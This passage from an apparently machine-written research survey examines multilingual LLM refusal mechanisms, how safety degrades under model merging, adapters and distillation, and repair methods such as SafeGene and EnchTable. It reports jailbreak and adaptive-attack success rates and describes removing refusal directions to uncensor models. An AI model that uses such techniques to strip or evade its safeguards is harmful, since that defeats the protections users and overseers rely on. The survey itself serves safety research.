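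If the standard deviation is 2 instead of 0.2, the language still retains 10% of the signal, but the AUC drops to 0.58 and no threshold separates the groups well. The retained component leaves out the spread of the scores, so by itself it can't distinguish a missing representation from an unused one.

The example can't explain the negative values. If harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones on average, the AUC should normally be below 0.5, however spread out the scores are. Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above 0.5 for Swahili and Amharic in the same versions of Llama and Qwen. Something in the studies' design must explain the conflict. All four studies tested Swahili in Qwen2.5 7B, which makes them easier to compare.

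| Study | Harmless prompts | Source of the harm signal | Layer in Qwen | Result for Swahili in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Everyday instructions, the same in every language | Ten high-resource languages | 15 | AUC far above chance |
| Balani and Panda | Look-alikes, the same in every language | English | 23 | AUC of 0.786 |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Harmful prompts with the harmful phrase replaced | Swahili | All | AUC of at least 0.85 |
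| Oppong and colleagues | A different dataset for English and Swahili | English | 16 | −1.1% retained |

The choice of harmless prompts is the most likely explanation. Oppong's team took the harmless English prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of translated sentences, and the rest from multilingual instruction data. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts in Twi therefore also reflects differences in topic and style, which could shrink or reverse the measured signal. The other three studies avoided this problem by using translations of the same prompts in every language.

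The layer matters less, at least for Qwen, where layers 15 and 16 are adjacent. It may matter more for Llama, where Oppong and colleagues again used layer 16 but Aziz's team found that removing the direction had the most effect at layer 10. The harmful prompts also differed: one set contained mainly explicit requests for help with crimes, while the other came from a broader collection called Do-Not-Answer, which includes a request to prescribe antidepressants. A model may represent a request for a prescription and a request for help with a crime as different kinds of problem.

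For Swahili, the studies with matched prompts are more convincing, and they show that the models represent harm. The evidence for a missing representation is much stronger in Amharic, Yorùbá, Zulu and Guaraní, where separation weakened even with matched prompts.

### Weak separation and attack success

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* measures how far harmful prompts lie from the region that harmless prompts occupy, and calls this distance the spatial margin. Attack success rates tended to be higher in languages whose margin fell further short of the English one.

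They used this shortfall to build a training method, spatial margin gap-based optimisation. The difference between the English margin and the other language's margin guides training on each example. The method resembles MPO, except that the target is a distance between representations instead of a gap in probability. It reduced attack success to near zero in low-resource languages in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, while preserving general multilingual performance.

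This is a strong practical result, but it doesn't show that the representation was missing. In the worked example, the distance between the groups falls from 6 to 0.6 while the AUC stays at 0.98. Attacks would then often succeed when the margin is small, even though the model could tell the prompts apart. Training that widens the margin would help in that case too, because it would move harmful prompts closer to the refusal threshold.

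Ivanova found a similar link in Qwen2.5 14B. The silhouette score for harmful and harmless prompts was 0.356 in English and 0.169 in Belarusian. It was between 0.046 and 0.085 in Yorùbá, Tajik and Bashkir, where the model complied with 62% to 92% of harmful requests.

### Universality by degrees

Ivanova's main purpose was to retest the claim that a refusal direction from one language works in others. In a language where the model already complies with most harmful requests, removing a direction can't raise compliance by much. She therefore divided the increase by the largest increase possible:

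```
effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)
```

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 92.0% to 99.1%, which is 89% of the possible increase. The few refusals the model produces in Tajik therefore seem to depend on the same mechanism as its English refusals. Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 24.7% to about 1% in Belarusian, but only to 43% in Tajik and 41% in Bashkir.

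Directions from the weakly protected languages had much less effect. Removing the Tajik direction left compliance in Tajik unchanged. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 72.2%, although removing a refusal direction should raise compliance. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, since directions transfer well from languages in which the model refuses at least fairly reliably, but not from those in which it hardly refuses.

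Her own figures suggest a slightly less negative view of Tajik than that conclusion. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian, or 63% of the possible increase, and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English, or 30%. A direction with no refusal signal would be unlikely to do that. Tajik prompts seem to contain a weak version of the signal, and removing it has an effect in languages where the model refuses more often.

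The signal may also sit at a different depth in different languages. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the directions, the Bashkir and English directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. They were most similar at layers 35 to 40, while the Tajik and English directions were most similar at around layers 20 to 25. A test at the best layer for English could therefore underestimate what the model represents in another language. This could also affect the measurements of the retained component, which Oppong's team made mainly at layer 16, and the look-alike test, which used the layer that worked best in English.

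The study tested one model on three new languages, and nobody with native proficiency checked the translations. But the results suggest that the choice between "missing" and "unused" is too simple, because in Tajik the signal appears to be present but weak, noisy and partly out of place.

### Repairs that change the language

Even when a safety signal is present, strengthening it can have side effects. Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested what happens when safety features are entangled with features that mark the prompt's language. They measured entanglement as the cosine similarity between the directions the two kinds of feature add to the residual stream. When the similarity is high, changing one kind is likely to disturb the other.

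Switching off the five features most closely associated with harmful responses in Hindi made harmful responses less frequent in all three models tested. In Llama and Qwen, where the similarity was 0.52 and 0.54, many responses also drifted out of Hindi, while in Gemma, where it was 0.04, they stayed in Hindi. About 95% of Gemma's responses remained fully fluent, compared with 76% of Llama's and 79% of Qwen's.

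In a second experiment, the researchers switched off the Vietnamese safety features associated with harmless responses and replaced the harmful-response features with their Chinese counterparts. The table shows how similar the two languages' features are and what happened to the responses.

| Model | Similarity of Vietnamese and Chinese features | Change in harmful responses | Change in the share of text in Vietnamese |
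|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | −6.3 points | −0.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22 | −1.9 points | −5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | −4.0 points | −61.3 points |

In Qwen, the edit made the model slightly safer and mostly stopped it from writing in Vietnamese. Choosing safety features orthogonal to the language features kept the responses in Vietnamese, but harmful responses fell by 12.4% in relative terms instead of 20.4%.

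Three models are too few to establish that this similarity predicts the damage in general, but the results are still a warning for anyone recalibrating refusal. Aziz and colleagues found that their method left accuracy on multiple-choice questions almost unchanged in four low-resource languages. A multiple-choice test can't show whether a longer response has drifted into another language, so a developer would need to check that separately.

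### When the model does not understand the request

Some failures occur because the model doesn't understand the request. Oppong's team asked Qwen2.5 in Twi how to make an offensive joke, and it replied in French that the question seemed to be in Wolof. Mistral offered to find a Swahili-speaking user a buyer for stolen goods. The paper says the model in the Mistral example clearly understood the request and only failed to refuse it, but its notes on the same example describe the model's understanding as limited.

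A model can also look safe because it misunderstands a request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examines how models respond after they retrieve a web page. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Of 200 non-harmful answers from these models in Chinese and Hindi, an automated judge classified only 40.0% as genuine refusals and 51.5% as cases where the model declined because of the language or produced nothing usable. Larger and commercial models did better, and genuine refusals made up at least 70% of their non-harmful answers in every language.

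A model that can't work out what a request is for needs better training in the language, and its refusals may improve along with its comprehension. Lowering its threshold for refusal is the wrong fix, because it would also refuse more of the harmless requests it misunderstands.

### Gaps that vary by request

A single threshold for each language also assumes that all requests lose about the same amount of signal. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that assumption in commercial models. They used MultiJail in ten languages and collected 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations, most of them the same models with different sampling settings.

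Their analysis borrows from educational testing, where statisticians estimate a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the pupil is a model and the right answer is a safe response:

```
P(safe) = σ( α [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )
```

The function σ converts any number into a probability. θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the difficulty the language adds to every prompt, and τ is the difficulty the language adds to this prompt in particular. α sets how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

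If α = 1, θ = 2 and β = 1, the model responds safely 73% of the time in English. In another language with δ = 0, γ = 0.3 and τ = 1.2, the rate falls to 38%. A lower refusal threshold for the whole language could offset γ, but it would not remove τ, the extra difficulty of this prompt.

The prompt-specific gap was larger than the language-wide one for 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps occurred more often for physical harms, such as theft and weapons, than for abstract ones, such as discrimination. This suggests that recalibration can fix part of the problem, but some concepts need better representations or their own training examples. The researchers couldn't check this directly because they had no access to the models' activations.

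Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these gaps, though a few mistakes were serious, such as a translation that turned hot-wiring a car into warming it. Native speakers also examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps and found cultural or conceptual mismatches in 12, including references to slurs specific to the United States.

The model's responses also varied more across repeated attempts in low-resource languages, as one would expect if more prompts fell close to the refusal threshold. A single response per prompt can therefore be misleading.

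English was the language with the most unsafe responses in 22 of the 61 configurations. These included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok and all four of DeepSeek, so the pattern covers fewer than 22 separate models. Across the Grok configurations, attacks succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues found misunderstanding in only 2.2% of the Grok responses they checked, so it doesn't explain the difference.

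## Whether safety survives reused adapters and merged weights

A model's safety also has to survive changes to its weights. A company might fine-tune a safe chat model on medical questions, merge it with a model that writes good code, and release the result without further safety training. The new domains here are tasks such as medicine and programming, and any safety the merged model has in them comes from the weights of the original models.

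### What an average keeps

A task vector records how a round of training changed a model's weights. Let θ₀ be the weights of a pretrained model and a the change that safety training makes, so the aligned model is θ₀ + a. Two developers start from that model. One trains it for mathematics, which adds m, and the other trains it for coding, which adds c. Averaging their models gives:

```
maths specialist:  θ₀ + a + m
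code specialist:   θ₀ + a + c
average:           θ₀ + a + ½m + ½c
```

Both parents contain the alignment update, so the average keeps all of it, along with half of each skill. Now suppose the second developer had started from θ₀ instead:

```
maths specialist:  θ₀ + a + m
code specialist:   θ₀ + c
average:           θ₀ + ½a + ½m + ½c
```

With only two weights, the base model might be (1, 2) and the aligned model (5, 2). If the maths and code specialists both start from the aligned model, they might be (5, 4) and (5, 8). Their average is (5, 6), so the first weight keeps its aligned value of 5. If the code specialist starts from the base model instead, it is (1, 8) and the average is (3, 6), which puts the first weight halfway back to its base value of 1.

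The same thing happens when a developer adds a task vector to an aligned model. If the code specialist was never aligned, its task vector relative to the aligned model is c − a, where c is the coding update and a is the alignment update. Adding 60% of that vector adds 60% of the coding update and removes 60% of the alignment update.

Even when both parents start from the aligned model, their later training can undo some of its safety. If the maths training reversed 40% of a and the coding training reversed none, averaging the parents' weights would keep 80% of a.

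Song and Zheng give a bound that helps explain why averaging usually preserves skills:

```
loss(average) ≤ ½ [ loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂) ] + (K/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²
```

Here K measures how sharply the loss can curve. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point stay close together, so the last term is small and the merged model's loss is at most slightly above the mean of its parents' losses. This bound is weak reassurance about safety when one parent is unsafe. If the loss measures unsafe behaviour and the parents score 0.1 and 2.1, the bound allows the merged model to score 1.1 or slightly more.

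### Why half an update may not give half the refusals

Refusal works roughly like a threshold, so a model that keeps half its alignment update may refuse almost everything it used to refuse, or almost nothing. Suppose safety training raises the average harmfulness score of harmful prompts from 2 to 8, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model refuses anything above 6. If the score rises in proportion to the update, a model with half the update has an average of 5 and refuses about 2% of harmful prompts. If the threshold were 4 instead, it would refuse about 98%.

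In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which have had safety and other chat training, varying the mix in steps of 10%. They wanted to make the models less overconfident, and the merging did so. On a hard multiple-choice test, an even merge of Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 44.1%, compared with 39.8% for the instruction-tuned model, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was half as large. Hu and colleagues suggest an even merge as a good default for larger models.

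They also ran two safety tests. ToxiGen measures toxicity, and a higher score is safer. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, and a lower score is safer.

| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma 3 12B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5 7B, ToxiGen | Gemma 3 12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5 7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.2 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
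| 70% | 54.6 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 82.8 | 56.4 | 58.4 |

At the recommended even split, Gemma was barely safer than the base model. With a 90% share of instruction-tuned weights, it had only about a third of the full safety gain, although it followed instructions nearly as well as the instruction-tuned model (76.2% against 77.1%). If ToxiGen is a fair measure of safety, merging reduces safety much more than it reduces the ability to follow instructions.

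The exact shape of the curve may be unreliable, because Gemma's base model and its first three merges all scored 43.2, which suggests that the test has a floor and can't register small improvements. Also, neither test counts refusals.

Hu and colleagues argue that the base model is a "safety floor", because anyone can already download it and a merge should be at least as safe, but their own results contradict this. All nine Qwen merges scored below the base model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points, and all nine Gemma merges scored higher than the base model on hazardous knowledge. The differences are small, and neighbouring merges are so similar that nine results are weaker evidence than nine independent tests would be.

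The argument also leaves out how useful a model is to someone with bad intentions. Gemma's base model followed 19.4% of the instructions in a standard test, and the even merge followed 47.5%. A model that follows more than twice as many instructions, with no measurable gain in safety, could do more harm than the base model.

A developer can't fix the problem by scaling the instruction-tuning update beyond its original size. When Hu's team tried this, the merged model still followed 75.4% of instructions with the update at 1.1 times its original size, but only 10.3% at 2 times.

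### Adding skills to a safe model

Researchers have known since 2024 that merging can damage safety. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues found that including an unsafe model makes the merged model less safe unless the developer deliberately includes safety in the merge. To prevent this, they used synthetic safety data and ran a new optimisation for every merge. They measured safety by giving models a fixed set of harmful prompts and using a classifier to label the responses.

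Ma, Shi and colleagues published a broader benchmark in *When Skills Meet Safety* (August 2026). They added each of two task vectors separately to three aligned models. One vector came from ordinary training in mathematics, and the other came from an "uncensored" version of the same model, from which the refusal direction had been removed. Using four merging methods at five strengths, they produced 120 merged models.

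On 400 fixed harmful requests, the original Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had attack success rates of 20% and 17%. Adding the uncensored vector raised these to as much as 61% and 54%, as expected. Adding the maths vector lowered the measured rates to as little as 9% and 7%, but most of this drop came from a scoring error on requests for copyrighted text. Mistral 7B started out much less safe, at 48%, and both vectors made it worse. The four merging methods gave nearly the same results, so the choice of models to merge matters more for safety than the choice of method.

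The merged models' responses to fixed requests were a poor predictor of their behaviour under attack. The table shows results for models with the maths vector, first when the team sent each request once and then when it tried several known jailbreak wordings.

| Model | Fixed requests | Jailbreak wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 10% | 66–76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 60% |
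| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% or less | 22–24% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14% | 14% |

Gemma looked safest on the fixed requests but was among the easiest to break. The researchers also ran an adaptive attack, which adjusts each request to the model it targets. The average attack success rate across the original Qwen 7B and three maths merges rose from 17.5% to 37.5%, while the rate for Llama rose only from 9.5% to 12.5%. Each test used 50 requests, so individual figures are uncertain, but the difference between the two models was consistent across three kinds of attack.

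Most of this weakness was present before merging. The original Gemma failed 64% of the time against the jailbreak wordings, slightly more than the merged version. Under the adaptive attack, the original Qwen failed 48% of the time, and its maths merges failed 28% to 38% of the time. A merged model inherits its parent's vulnerabilities along with its refusals, so developers need to test a safe-looking parent under attack before building on it.

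### Merging with safety in mind

Some methods try to keep a merge from damaging safety. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges a safety-trained adapter only into the layers where fine-tuning has moved a model away from safe behaviour. In a Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned on school mathematics, it changed 29 adapter layers. The model then scored 78.5% in mathematics, more than before the merge, and gave fewer harmful responses than the original chat model.

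Ma's team tested a method that removes the unsafe part of a task vector before adding it. They subtracted the weights of an uncensored model from those of its aligned original and used the main directions of the difference as a "safety subspace". If P projects a vector onto that subspace, then:

```
overlap = ‖Pτ‖² / ‖τ‖²
τ′      = τ − Pτ
```

If the task vector is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, the overlap is 9/25, or 36%, and the method adds (0, 4) instead of (3, 4). In the real models, the overlap was about 99% for the uncensored vectors and about 0.1% for the maths vectors. The 99% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the subspace also came from the uncensored model.

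The method worked well in that favourable case. When the researchers added 60% of the uncensored vector to Qwen, attacks with fixed requests succeeded 46% of the time. The projection lowered that rate to 18% without changing the model's mathematics score. In Mistral, the projection lowered the rate from 59% back to the original 48%, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 66% of the time.

The projection failed on a model that someone had uncensored by ordinary fine-tuning instead of by removing a direction. That model's vector had an overlap of only 0.1%, so it looked as harmless as a vector for mathematics. Merging it into Qwen raised the attack success rate from 20% to 47%, and the projection lowered the rate only to 45%. A vector from an ordinary set of instructions, with an overlap of 3.4%, also raised the rate to 28%. A low overlap is therefore no evidence that a vector is safe to add.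 Testing the donor model would have revealed the problem.

Without an aligned parent, a developer can sometimes strengthen what remains of a model's own safety. Abu Shairah and colleagues applied their rank-one edit to the Dolphin models, which had been trained to ignore safety. Most of these models' activations contained too little refusal to give a usable direction, so the researchers added a prompt telling the model to reject harmful requests, extracted the direction with the prompt in place, and then removed the prompt.

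When the direction was extracted with the prompt, the edit raised the share of harmful requests that a 3-billion-parameter Dolphin model based on Qwen2.5 answered safely from 50.0% to 86.0%. Without the prompt, the edit lowered the share to 33.6%. In the 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, the edit raised it to 100% with the prompt and 88.9% without it, probably because uncensoring had left more of that model's original refusal mechanism in place. The gains were smaller against jailbreaks. In the Llama-based model, the edit reduced the success rate of one set of attacks only from 90.3% to 82.3%.

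### A safety adapter that developers can reuse

Repairing each fine-tuned model separately becomes expensive when a company updates its models every few weeks. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, instead make one safety adapter for a family of models and attach it to each new version. Their method has three stages:

1. **Distil safety into an adapter.** The researchers take an aligned model and a copy whose safety they have deliberately weakened. They add an adapter to every layer of the weakened copy and train only the adapters, so that the copy learns to respond to harmful requests as the aligned model does. Harmless examples help preserve its other abilities.
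2. **Choose the layers.** They measure how strongly each layer's activations respond to harmful and harmless prompts. They keep the adapters in the layers where the difference is largest, about 70% of them in the main Qwen experiment.
3. **Adjust the strength.** They attach the chosen adapters to a fine-tuned model and learn one number per layer from a few examples in the new domain.

The last stage is simple enough to write in one line:

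```
W′(layer) = W(layer) + α(layer) × B(layer) A(layer)
```

The adapter's matrices, B and A, stay fixed. Each α starts at 1, and training adjusts it while discouraging large departures from 1. For a model with 28 layers, this means learning about 20 numbers instead of millions.

The team fine-tuned five small models on four tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic and judging whether film reviews were positive. Across three sets of harmful requests, the average attack success rate was 32.2% before fine-tuning, 39.9% after it, and 28.4% with the safety adapter. Average accuracy on the tasks stayed at 90.1%, though these tasks don't measure over-refusal. The adapter lowered the attack success rate by 21.5 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B but by only 4.4 points in Llama 3 8B.

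Most of the improvement came from the reused adapter itself. On one of the three test sets, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B had an average attack success rate of 49.6%. Attaching the adapter with every scale α fixed at 1 lowered the rate to about 36%, and learning the scales instead lowered it to 34.6%. This is good evidence that a single safety update can serve several tasks, at least when the models share a starting point.

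The absolute rates are much less certain because they depend on the judge. The main judge, a small model trained to detect harmful responses, counted about 43% of attacks on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B models as successful. A newer language model judged a sample of 2,400 responses and found 80 successful attacks, or about 3%. With the safety adapter, it found 11. Both judges found an improvement, but their results differ on whether the fine-tuned models had a serious problem.

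In the same paper's comparison on Qwen2.5 7B, *SafeMERGE* reduced the average attack success rate across two sets of harmful requests from 47.5% to 37.8%, while SafeGene reduced it to 33.8%. Ma's team, however, found that *SafeMERGE* matched their projection method on fixed requests and jailbreak wordings. Researchers often find that their new method beats older ones, so ranking these methods requires an independent comparison.

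### Borrowing a safety vector from another model

In *ENCHTABLE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) create a safety vector without training the target model. They fine-tune a surrogate, an aligned model of the same architecture, on harmful questions and answers until it loses its safety. Subtracting the damaged surrogate's weights from the original's gives the vector, Δ, which they can add to other models.

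They make two changes to this basic recipe. While damaging the surrogate, they replace the model with a linear approximation around its original weights, which helps separate safety from other abilities. They then scale the vector before adding it:

```
α    = β ‖τ(task)‖ / ‖Δ‖
θ′ᵢ  = θᵢ + α e^(−sᵢ) Δᵢ
```

The first line scales the safety vector so that its overall length is a fixed fraction β of the task vector's length. In the second line, sᵢ measures how much the two vectors interfere in layer i. For example, if the task vector has length 10, the safety vector has length 0.5, and β is 0.1, then α is 2, which doubles the safety vector's length to 1. A layer with no interference gets the full amount, and a layer with sᵢ = 1 gets 37% of it.

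The table compares EnchTable with RESTA, an older method that adds a safety vector without this scaling. All three specialists are versions of Llama 3 8B, and the EnchTable results come from changing only the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers.

| Specialist | Unsafe responses, before | RESTA | EnchTable | Task score, before | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 67.4% | 61.6% | 64.4% |
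| Mathematics | 47.1% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 59.7% | 44.3% | 59.6% |
| Medicine | 8.3% | 23.3% | 0.2% | 73.7% | 61.7% | 73.8% |

RESTA's safety vector made the medical model less safe but the other two safer, so a vector that improves safety in one domain can reduce it in another. Other methods failed more severely. Safe LoRA, which projects a model's fine-tuning update onto a safe subspace, left the mathematics specialist with a task score of 3.0% and a higher rate of unsafe responses than before.

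EnchTable also helped with other architectures, though less completely. Unsafe responses fell from 32.4% to 5.4% in a coding model based on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 64.8% to 15.0% in a general model based on Mistral 7B. Coding scores rose slightly in both. Against ten kinds of jailbreak, the Llama specialists with EnchTable usually did better than Meta's own safety-trained version. But when attackers misrepresented the purpose of a request, the coding and mathematics models still gave unsafe responses between a quarter and almost half of the time.

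The scaling was essential. With the vector at its original size, the coding model gave unsafe responses 80.6% of the time and its coding score did not change, probably because the vector was too small to have any effect. The scaling therefore seems to have helped mainly by enlarging the vector. With scaling but without the linear approximation, unsafe responses fell only to 63.7%, and the coding score dropped to 57.7%.

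The safety vector also works well only within a narrow range of strengths. In the coding model, unsafe responses were rarest when β was around 0.12 and became more common above that, so a developer who assumes that a stronger vector is always safer could make the model less safe. Finding the right strength takes some safety testing in the new domain, which reduces the saving from reusing the vector.

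### Moving a direction between different kinds of model

Adding one model's weight changes to another makes sense only if their weights correspond, so Song and Zheng treat a common starting model as the most important condition for merging. SafeGene and EnchTable officially require only a compatible architecture, but SafeGene's experiments used targets fine-tuned from the model that supplied the adapter, and EnchTable's main specialists all belong to the Llama 3 8B family. These results don't show that either method would work between models that share only a compatible architecture.

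Moving a direction in activation space is more flexible, because the developer can learn how one model's activations correspond to another's. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* by applying safety directions from language models to image and video generators.

The directions came from 1,000 pairs of prompts, each pair describing the same scene with and without something unsafe. The team fitted the map between the two models on 27,000 harmless captions and other texts. They rescaled each converted direction before adding it to the generator's activations.

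The table shows results for two image generators on 4,703 prompts likely to produce unsafe images. FID is a standard measure of how much generated images differ from a reference set, so lower is better. Each map was either a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles, or a more flexible linear map.

| Direction added | FLUX.1 Schnell, unsafe images | FID | Qwen-Image, unsafe images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
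| None | 30.7% | 29.2 | 38.4% | 31.5 |
| Random | 28.1% | 31.8 | 22.2% | 42.1 |
| Learned in the generator itself | 8.5% | 35.3 | 16.3% | 34.6 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B, by rotation | 3.8% | 34.4 | 8.7% | 43.1 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B, by linear map | 11.0% | 35.5 | 17.1% | 33.9 |
| From Mistral 7B, by rotation | 3.3% | 48.7 | 14.1% | 39.7 |

The random directions serve as a control, because a generator that produces poor images also produces fewer recognisably unsafe ones. In Qwen-Image, a random direction cut unsafe images by 16 points and made image quality much worse. Llama's rotated direction damaged quality about as much but left far fewer unsafe images, so the direction itself must matter. With the linear map, Qwen-Image produced fewer unsafe images than with the random direction and lost much less quality.

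The trade-off between safety and image quality was worst in a third generator, Z-Image-Turbo. Llama's rotated direction lowered the share of unsafe images from 30.4% to 0.2%, but FID more than doubled, from 31.7 to 73.5. Image quality fell so far that a developer could hardly use this setting. The linear map reduced quality less, with an FID of 42.2, but left 10.5% of images unsafe.

These results support the idea that separately trained models represent unsafe content in similar ways. They are weaker evidence about image generation, because the method changes the part of the generator that processes the text prompt. In Qwen-Image, that part is a Qwen model that handles text and images. The method therefore transfers the safety direction from one system that processes text to another, and it can't correct anything unsafe that a generator adds after processing a harmless prompt.

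| Method | What source and target must share | What the new model's developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain merging | Architecture and, in practice, a common starting model | The weights of both models |
| SafeGene | Architecture, with adapters in the same places | A few safety examples from the new domain |
| EnchTable | Architecture | The pretrained weights from before fine-tuning, and an aligned surrogate |
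| Mapped direction | Similar relations between meanings, but not architecture | Harmless texts to run through both models, and access to activations |

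## Whether a student model inherits its teacher's values

Unlike merging weights or reusing adapters, distillation transfers safety through the teacher's outputs, so it also works when the teacher has a different architecture or is a commercial model that a developer can only query. Developers mostly use it to give small, cheap models much of a large model's ability. If a large teacher reliably refuses harmful requests in Bengali, training a small student on those refusals ought to make the student safer in Bengali too.

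In experiments so far, student models have become less safe while learning from safe teachers, and some have picked up traits that don't appear in their training data.

### What the student learns to match

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer collects the teacher's responses and fine-tunes the student on them. If the developer can also see the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, the student can learn to match those instead:

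```
L(responses)     = −Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ)
L(probabilities) = Σₜ Σᵥ qₜ(v) log [ qₜ(v) / pₜ(v) ]
```

Here yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's response, and pₜ(v) and qₜ(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v at that position. The second loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose a teacher begins its response to a harmful request with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, while the student uses each word half the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. A single sampled response would probably start with "Sorry", and the student would learn nothing from it about the 10% chance of "Sure". The teacher's probabilities therefore contain more information per example than sampled responses do, including about the teacher's weaknesses.

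Some methods swap p and q, which penalises the student more for favouring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each position, so the student gets feedback on its own mistakes.

None of these losses depends on why the teacher responded as it did. Suppose every training prompt containing the word "explosive" is harmful, and the teacher refuses them all. A student that refuses any prompt containing that word would match the teacher on these prompts. But it would also refuse a question about explosive safety in quarries, and it might answer a harmful request that avoids the word.

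### Safe responses that made students less safe

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to pass on a teacher model's refusals to three smaller models in many languages. They gave the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, then trained adapters for the smaller models on its responses. They tested the students on MultiJail, where attacks on the teacher succeeded 3.1% of the time. Six of the ten MultiJail languages, including Swahili and Javanese, were not in the training data.

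| Student | Before | Trained on all responses | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students became easier to attack after training on the full set of responses. When the team repeated the training with different random seeds, Llama's increase was indistinguishable from noise, but the other two persisted. The rate of successful attacks on Gemma rose by at least 14 points in high-, medium- and low-resource languages alike. Adapters weren't the cause, since training all of Gemma's weights also raised the rate, to 19.8%. Among larger students, the rate rose by 8.4 points in Llama 2 13B and 6.8 in Gemma 3 12B, but by less than one point in Qwen3 14B.

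The most likely cause is the careful answers that o1-mini often gave in addition to short refusals. These answers came close to a harmful subject without becoming harmful, such as a discussion of a controversial historical event. An automated judge classified 33% of the responses as careful answers of this kind and 57% as simple refusals. A student that copies the careful answers may learn to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where to stop.

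Training on simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally. Gemma improved on its first result but was still more than twice as easy to attack as before any distillation. The filtering also shrank the training set, which could account for part of the change. Still, the result fits the experiments with RefusEU, where every preferred response was a refusal and training made models much safer. All three students lost between 4 and 9 points on school mathematics, with or without filtering.

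The results in unseen languages depended on what the student could already do. Before distillation, 87% of Qwen's Swahili responses were irrelevant or incoherent. After distillation, that share fell, and the share of unsafe responses rose by about the same amount. Qwen's Swahili had improved enough that it gave usable answers to some harmful requests it had previously failed to refuse but answered poorly. Attacks on Llama succeeded slightly less often after distillation in both Swahili and Javanese.

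### Losing refusals on harmless data

Most distillation is not done for safety. A developer who wants a small model that follows instructions well chooses an aligned student and assumes it will still refuse harmful requests after training. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* by training students on about 15,000 ordinary instructions. Each student learned partly from the reference answers and partly from the output probabilities of a larger model in its own family.

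The team also varied the chat template, the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's response. They trained students with and without it, but tested all of them with it, as in a deployed chatbot. The table shows attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests. The last column shows a control in which the student learned from the reference answers alone, with no teacher.

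| Student | Test | Before | Distilled without template | Distilled with template | No teacher, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |
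| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |

Every student became less safe when the training used the chat template. But fine-tuning without a teacher reduced safety just as much in Qwen, and in Gemma on SORRY-Bench, so much of the loss comes from further training on data with no refusals. Llama's result on HarmBench is the clearest case of the teacher's probabilities making the loss worse.

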